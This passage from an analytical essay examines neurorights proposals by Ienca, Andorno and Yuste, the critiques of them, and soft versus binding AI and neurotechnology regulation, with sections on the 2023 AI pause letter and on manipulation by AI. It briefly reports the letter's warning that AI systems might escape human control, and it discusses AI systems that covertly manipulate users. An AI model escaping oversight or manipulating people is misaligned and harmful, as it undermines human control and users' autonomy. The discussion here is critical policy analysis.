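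The assessment would still leave gaps in protection. The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, although researchers can sometimes re-identify people from brain recordings. The regulation also relaxes some rules for scientific research, including research by private companies. Ienca wants companies to be more open about the purposes of their research, and he wants people to be able to object to further uses of their data.

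### Rafael Yuste's five rights

About half a year after the 2017 article, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and 24 colleagues published a call for neurorights in *Nature*. Yuste's initiative at Columbia University developed it into a list of five rights and lobbied governments to adopt them, most successfully in Chile. He has continued to campaign, and in the La Prensa interview *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología* he calls legal protection for mental privacy indispensable.

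| Yuste's right | Closest right in the 2017 article | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Psychological continuity | Aims to stop technology from disrupting the "sense of self", with no mention of consent |
| Free will | Cognitive liberty | Promises people "ultimate control" over their decisions |
| Mental privacy | Mental privacy | Adds strict rules on the sale and transfer of neural data |
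| Equal access to mental augmentation | None | Concerns the fair distribution of a benefit |
| Protection from algorithmic bias | None | Applies to machine learning in general |

Yuste's list has no separate right to mental integrity. It goes further on fairness than Ienca and Andorno, whose article hardly discusses the subject because it covers only the right to refuse neurotechnology. In *On Neurorights* (2021), a survey of the debate, Ienca objects that free will is an ability people may or may not have, and that it is unclear how an entitlement follows from it. He adds that protection from algorithmic bias is just as relevant to finance or chatbots as to the brain.

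### Objections and replies

According to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, the dominant view in the literature is that existing rights are enough. Bublitz (2022) defends this view in *Novel Neurorights* and sharply attacks Yuste's list. He points out that drafters word human rights abstractly so that they can apply to unforeseen cases. He thinks the general right to privacy already implies mental privacy, and he challenges supporters of a separate right to explain how privacy of the mind differs in principle from privacy of the bedroom. If data protection law leaves out some neural data, legislators can add them to the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

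*On Neurorights* appeared a few months before Bublitz's article and already concedes much of this. Ienca accepts that nobody should add rights unnecessarily. He suggests treating neurorights by default as new interpretations of existing rights, and calling them new only if they pass tests such as Alston's. He still thinks the existing rights need work. Freedom of thought, for example, has historical ties to religion and conscience, and he warns in his Council of Europe report that a right protecting only beliefs would leave out perceptions, memories and desires. He also notes there that the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention prohibits genetic discrimination but has no equivalent for brain data.

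These are good reasons to develop the law, which Bublitz also wants, but they don't establish that it needs a new category of human rights. *Neurorights*, an article on Brazilian law, likewise reports that some scholars see neurorights as existing human rights in a new form.

**More rights would devalue the ones we have.** Bublitz adds that human rights limit what a democratic majority may decide, so every new right has a downside. Strict rules for neural data could obstruct useful research, and strong mental privacy could keep evidence from the courts. In a related point about Chile, *Neurorights in the Constitution* argues that a society can value something, and teach people to use technology responsibly, without turning that value into a right.

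Ienca again responds by proposing to test each candidate. But Bublitz, who also uses Alston's criteria, finds that none of Yuste's five rights meets them. His finding does not automatically apply to the four rights proposed in 2017, which Ienca and Andorno define in more detail and connect with existing law. It does bear on mental privacy, which is on both lists and which Bublitz considers precise enough but redundant.

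**The concepts are too vague.** Philosophers have argued about free will for centuries, and Bublitz thinks courts should not have to settle the matter. "Identity" can mean a person's character, membership of a group or being the same person over time. Ienca largely agrees. He admits that scholars still define neurorights in different ways and that "manipulation" has no clear definition, and he calls for a common terminology.

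That is a sensible plan, but it leaves judges with little guidance for now. Suppose a court orders an offender to take a drug that alters the mind without causing harm. The philosopher Thomas Douglas understands mental integrity as a right against mental interference, so the drug might violate it. Under Ienca and Andorno's definitions, the drug violates cognitive liberty but not mental integrity, because they count only harmful interference as a violation of mental integrity. Psychological continuity is vaguer still. The 2017 article suggests that it could protect people from subliminal advertising, but ordinary advertising also changes preferences, often without anyone noticing.

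Bublitz complains that campaigners exaggerate mind reading and mix present dangers with science fiction. In 2022 he expected neurotechnology to take another decade to cause widespread human rights concerns. The 2017 article is partly open to this criticism. It reports that brain scans could detect lies with about 90 percent reliability, a figure from researchers linked to a company that sold the service.

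In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, the Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora (2026) asks whether neural data can be traced to an individual as DNA can. The experiment with 45 volunteers suggests that this is sometimes possible, but recognising one of 45 people in a laboratory is far easier than finding a stranger in a national database. The stronger reason to protect neural data is what they may reveal about a person whose identity is already known.

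Ienca's Council of Europe report is more careful than the 2017 article. He writes that neurotechnology could not yet decode the full content of a thought. Software could tell from brain scans that someone was watching a running dog, but not that the person was thinking of a particular pet. He also warns that many consumer devices are imprecise and that little evidence supports their makers' claims. But he considers these limits temporary, since mental states arise from brain activity and both devices and algorithms keep improving. The later experiments on inner speech partly support him, because they worked for sentences imagined on request but not for open-ended thought.

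## Guidelines, binding law and the call to pause AI

If the limits of brain decoding are temporary, governments must choose between legislating early and relying on guidelines until the technology matures. Ienca had already addressed this choice for AI in a 2020 report for the Council of Europe, written with Vayena. They accept that soft law can influence public decisions and how developers build systems, but they reject it as a substitute for "mandatory governance", their term for binding rules.

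### Why guidelines are not enough

Their main reason is a conflict of interest. A company that writes rules for its own AI also profits from that AI, so it may promote self-regulation to avoid legislation or make it look unnecessary. They cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group on AI, who observed that the private sector shapes much of the debate on AI ethics. Their findings on fairness fit this suspicion, because companies again favoured technical solutions and government agencies favoured outside oversight. However, Ienca and Vayena present this avoidance of law as a risk and do not document a case in which a company's ethics code prevented a law from being passed.

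They also object that guideline writers often ignore existing law. Many documents call for transparency without mentioning that the GDPR already obliges organisations to tell people how they use personal data, or that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes disclosure duties on users of credit reports. A company that reads only the guideline could think a legal duty is voluntary. Research ethics boards cannot make up for missing law either, because they mostly review academic studies and would need much wider powers to examine products that companies and governments use.

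Ienca and Vayena recommend that lawmakers prioritize the five principles on which the guidelines converge, including transparency and privacy. They expect better compliance with rules based on widely accepted principles. This is the weakest step in their argument, since a company can endorse "fairness" without accepting any particular rule. A statute on lending, for example, might have to specify whether a bank must approve different groups at similar rates or only apply the same criteria to everyone, and a bank that endorses fairness could still object to either requirement.

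They see part of this problem. They give policymakers the task of settling what the principles mean and expect the public to disagree about the result, so they ask for a transparent process of democratic deliberation before the principles become law. They also want ways to settle disagreements between world regions, and more guidelines from Africa and South America, so that richer countries don't decide for everyone. They don't say who would take part in the deliberation or how it would lead to a decision.

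They also do not want legislators to neglect sustainability, dignity and solidarity as the guidelines do. They suggest that technology ministries work with environmental agencies and labour ministries, and that governments assess how AI could promote human rights as well as violate them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Many guidelines call for public trust in AI. Ienca and Vayena reply that trust is a relationship between a person and whoever or whatever they trust, whereas trustworthiness is a characteristic of the trusted party. Neither guarantees the other. Patients may trust a diagnostic program that often makes mistakes, or refuse to use one that is very accurate.

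Increasing trust in AI and making AI trustworthy require different measures. Several documents, especially from companies, recommend education and awareness campaigns to increase trust. If a medical program makes frequent mistakes, a campaign that persuades patients to trust it will leave them worse off. A few documents warn that trust may also reduce scrutiny of the companies that make AI. Better testing would improve the program whether or not patients noticed, so it makes more sense for the law to require trustworthiness than to promote trust.

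Ienca returned to the subject in a 2025 article with Georg Starke about combining AI with neurotechnology, for example in implants that monitor brain activity and adjust their stimulation in response. According to TUM's *AI, neurotechnology and society* (2025), they regard trust as a problem for society as a whole that good technical performance alone can't solve. They call for inclusive design, open communication and accountable governance. They also warn that trust should not replace regulation, a new form of the 2020 warning.

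### The case for starting with soft law

Supporters of soft law can point out that technology often changes while legislators are still drafting rules for it, whereas an organisation can revise a guideline in weeks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT had reached the public. Its draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them later.

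Soft law can also serve as a basis for later statutes, which is why Andorno would start with it in neurotechnology. In AI, for example, the OECD defined an AI system in a non-binding recommendation, and the EU adopted a very similar definition in the AI Act. Legislators had a text to work from, and companies already knew the wording.

Ienca and Vayena could accept all of this, because they object only to stopping at soft law. It is hard to tell a guideline that prepares for a law from one that postpones it, and speed doesn't help with that. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics*, an article from 2026, gives a further reason not to stop at soft law. If competition rewards companies for secrecy and questionable uses of data, a firm that behaves better on its own may lose business. Binding rules would put its competitors under the same obligation. The article proposes giving the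 public, auditors and regulators different levels of access, rather than requiring full openness.

The Council of Europe did go on to make binding law. The committee that received the 2020 report was studying whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a successor committee negotiated one, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and they can choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies by other measures. It is therefore most flexible about private companies, whose self-regulation worried Ienca and Vayena most.

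### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

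The letter mainly argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their developers could understand, predict or reliably control. It warned that machines might spread propaganda, replace human workers and eventually escape human control, and it objected to letting unelected technology executives decide whether to take these risks. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to agree on safety protocols, while governments worked on regulation.

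The organisers answered their critics a few days later in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They stressed that the pause would affect only the few developers able to train such large models, not other research or existing products. They suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computation in a training run, since it is a good proxy for a system's power. They also thought that many laboratories would welcome a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on. They cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

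Critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, some also complained that it aimed at the wrong targets and favoured the established companies. The organisers replied that they also took discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power seriously, and that people could work on present and future harms at the same time. They told those who doubted that human-level AI was close that existing systems could already do damage, citing a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design model to propose new biochemical weapons.

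Ienca replied to the letter with *Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published less than four weeks later, on 17 April 2023.

No leading laboratory paused, and companies have since released many systems more powerful than GPT-4. None of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed for *Why They're Worried* had strong confidence that a pause was realistic.

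The letter first asked for voluntary restraint, so the conflict of interest that Ienca and Vayena had described in 2020 also applied to it. The organisers' answer was a public commitment by all laboratories, which would have removed the fear of falling behind, but each laboratory would still have had to trust the others to keep it. By October 2025 the institute was addressing governments directly. According to L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la Superintelligenza Artificiale* (2025), the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build and control it safely. The newspaper reported more than 800 signatures and objected that the appeal could distract from real problems.

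### Manipulation by AI

The risk of propaganda raised in the letter overlaps with a subject Ienca covered in a separate article that year, *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*. He proposes four conditions for manipulation: the influence is intentional, it benefits the manipulator at the target's expense or at least more than the target, it is not transparent to the target, and it violates the target's autonomy. In digital manipulation, someone designs a technology to bypass a person's reasoning in this way.

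Persuasion differs because it gives people reasons they can examine and reject. A betting app that truthfully tells a customer the odds on a match have improved is using persuasion, even if the company hopes to profit. If the app infers from late-night typing that the customer is lonely and losing self-control, and secretly chooses that moment to offer a free bet, it meets all four conditions.

Ienca considers manipulation through AI the same in kind as what people have always done to each other, but he thinks it may be more likely to succeed, because software can work automatically, on a very large scale and without its targets noticing. He also treats it as a violation of cognitive liberty. This extends the right well beyond the 2017 article, which applied it only to the coercive use of neurotechnology. A betting app, for example, can manipulate its users without recording their brain activity.

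The intention condition in Ienca's definition is hard to apply to systems that learn. A recommendation program trained only to keep people watching may start making viewers anxious because anxious viewers watch longest, even though nobody planned this. The definition could still apply if the company noticed the effect and kept the program running, but before then it is hard to say whose intention counts.

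The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, deals with this case more directly. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, so the distortion need not be intended. But the ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Ienca's definition has no such threshold, so it covers many small manipulations that the article does not prohibit.

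### From neurorights to rules

The proposals to protect the mind have also led to official texts, only some of which bind anyone.

| Text | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Binds the Chilean authorities |
| Chilean Supreme Court's Emotiv ruling (2023) | Binds the parties to the case |
| Laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut (2024–2025) | Bind the organisations that each law covers |
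| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (2025) | Does not bind states |
| UN Secretary-General's report on neurotechnology in justice (2026) | Does not bind states |
| European Group on Ethics' statement on neuro-AI (2026) | Does not bind the European Commission, which it advises |

Chile's amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect physical and mental integrity. It leaves the detailed conditions to ordinary legislation, which must especially protect brain activity and information derived from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023 in Guido Girardi's case against the US company Emotiv. Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought Emotiv's Insight, a consumer EEG headset, and objected that the company stored his brain data in its cloud. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it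 used anonymised data for research.

The court held that using the data for research required separate, specific consent, even if the company had anonymised them. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the Chilean health and customs authorities to examine the headset. The judgment addresses the gap for anonymised data that Ienca had identified in the GDPR. But the court also relied on the constitution's older protection of privacy, so Girardi might have won even without the amendment.

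In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own rules in 2025. As Bublitz recommends, these legislators mostly extended existing categories of protected data without declaring a new human right.

Colorado's law covers neural data only if an organisation uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone. A company that measures a customer's attention with a headset could argue that it does neither. California's law has no such condition, but it excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. Its rules on neural data therefore cover an EEG recording that shows anxiety but not anxiety inferred from someone's typing. Ienca and Malgieri's concept of mental data would cover both.

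UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025, according to TUM's *UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology* (2025). It asks governments to keep neurotechnology inclusive and affordable and to protect human rights. UNESCO's constitution only obliges member states to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, so the text does not bind them as a treaty would, although TUM's *Setting the boundaries* (2025) says it entered into force on 12 November. Ienca belonged to the expert group that prepared the draft, but government representatives then negotiated the text, so it is not a statement of his personal views.

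**The United Nations.** António Guterres, the Secretary-General, devoted an August 2026 report to neurotechnology in police work, courts and prisons. Police in India have already used Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling since the 2000s, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that forcing people to take a related brain-wave test violates their protection against self-incrimination. Suspects may still consent before a magistrate, and some ask for the newer test, hoping to clear their names.

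Guterres recommends that states prohibit all compulsory or coercive uses of neurotechnology in the justice system, including lie detection, attempts to decode thoughts or memories, and changes to brain activity. Any use should require access to an independent lawyer and informed consent that the person can withdraw. Because a suspect in custody is under pressure, courts should examine such consent especially strictly. Independent scientists should test the reliability of any brain evidence before a court admits it.

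Guterres would rule out court-ordered brain scans and forced treatment of dangerous offenders, which Ienca and Andorno did not exclude. His stricter position is easier to defend while the scans are unreliable, since a court would gain little from them. If they became accurate, a state that followed his advice would have to give up evidence that might convict a murderer, unless the suspect agreed to be scanned.

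The report also discusses the gaming headset scenario. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the report warns that governments could obtain consumer device data or introduce it in court without recognising how sensitive it is. Guterres therefore wants neural data to have the highest level of legal protection, with limits on its sale and reuse. His recommendations have no timetable.

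The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies considers data protection too narrow a starting point. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, published in September 2026, it asks the EU to look at the whole infrastructure of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices that together collect brain data and turn them into products. It is concerned about a feedback loop in which a system infers someone's mental state, adapts to it, influences the person and then measures the result.

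A headset that plays calming music when it detects stress is a harmless version. The same loop could learn which sounds make a tired user keep shopping. Requiring consent for the recording might not prevent this, because the user could agree without foreseeing how the system would use the recording. Ienca and Malgieri's proposed impact assessment would identify part of the problem, but it would cover one organisation's data processing at a time, while the headset, the AI model and the shop may belong to different companies. The group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it asks for rules proportionate to both present systems and plausible future ones.
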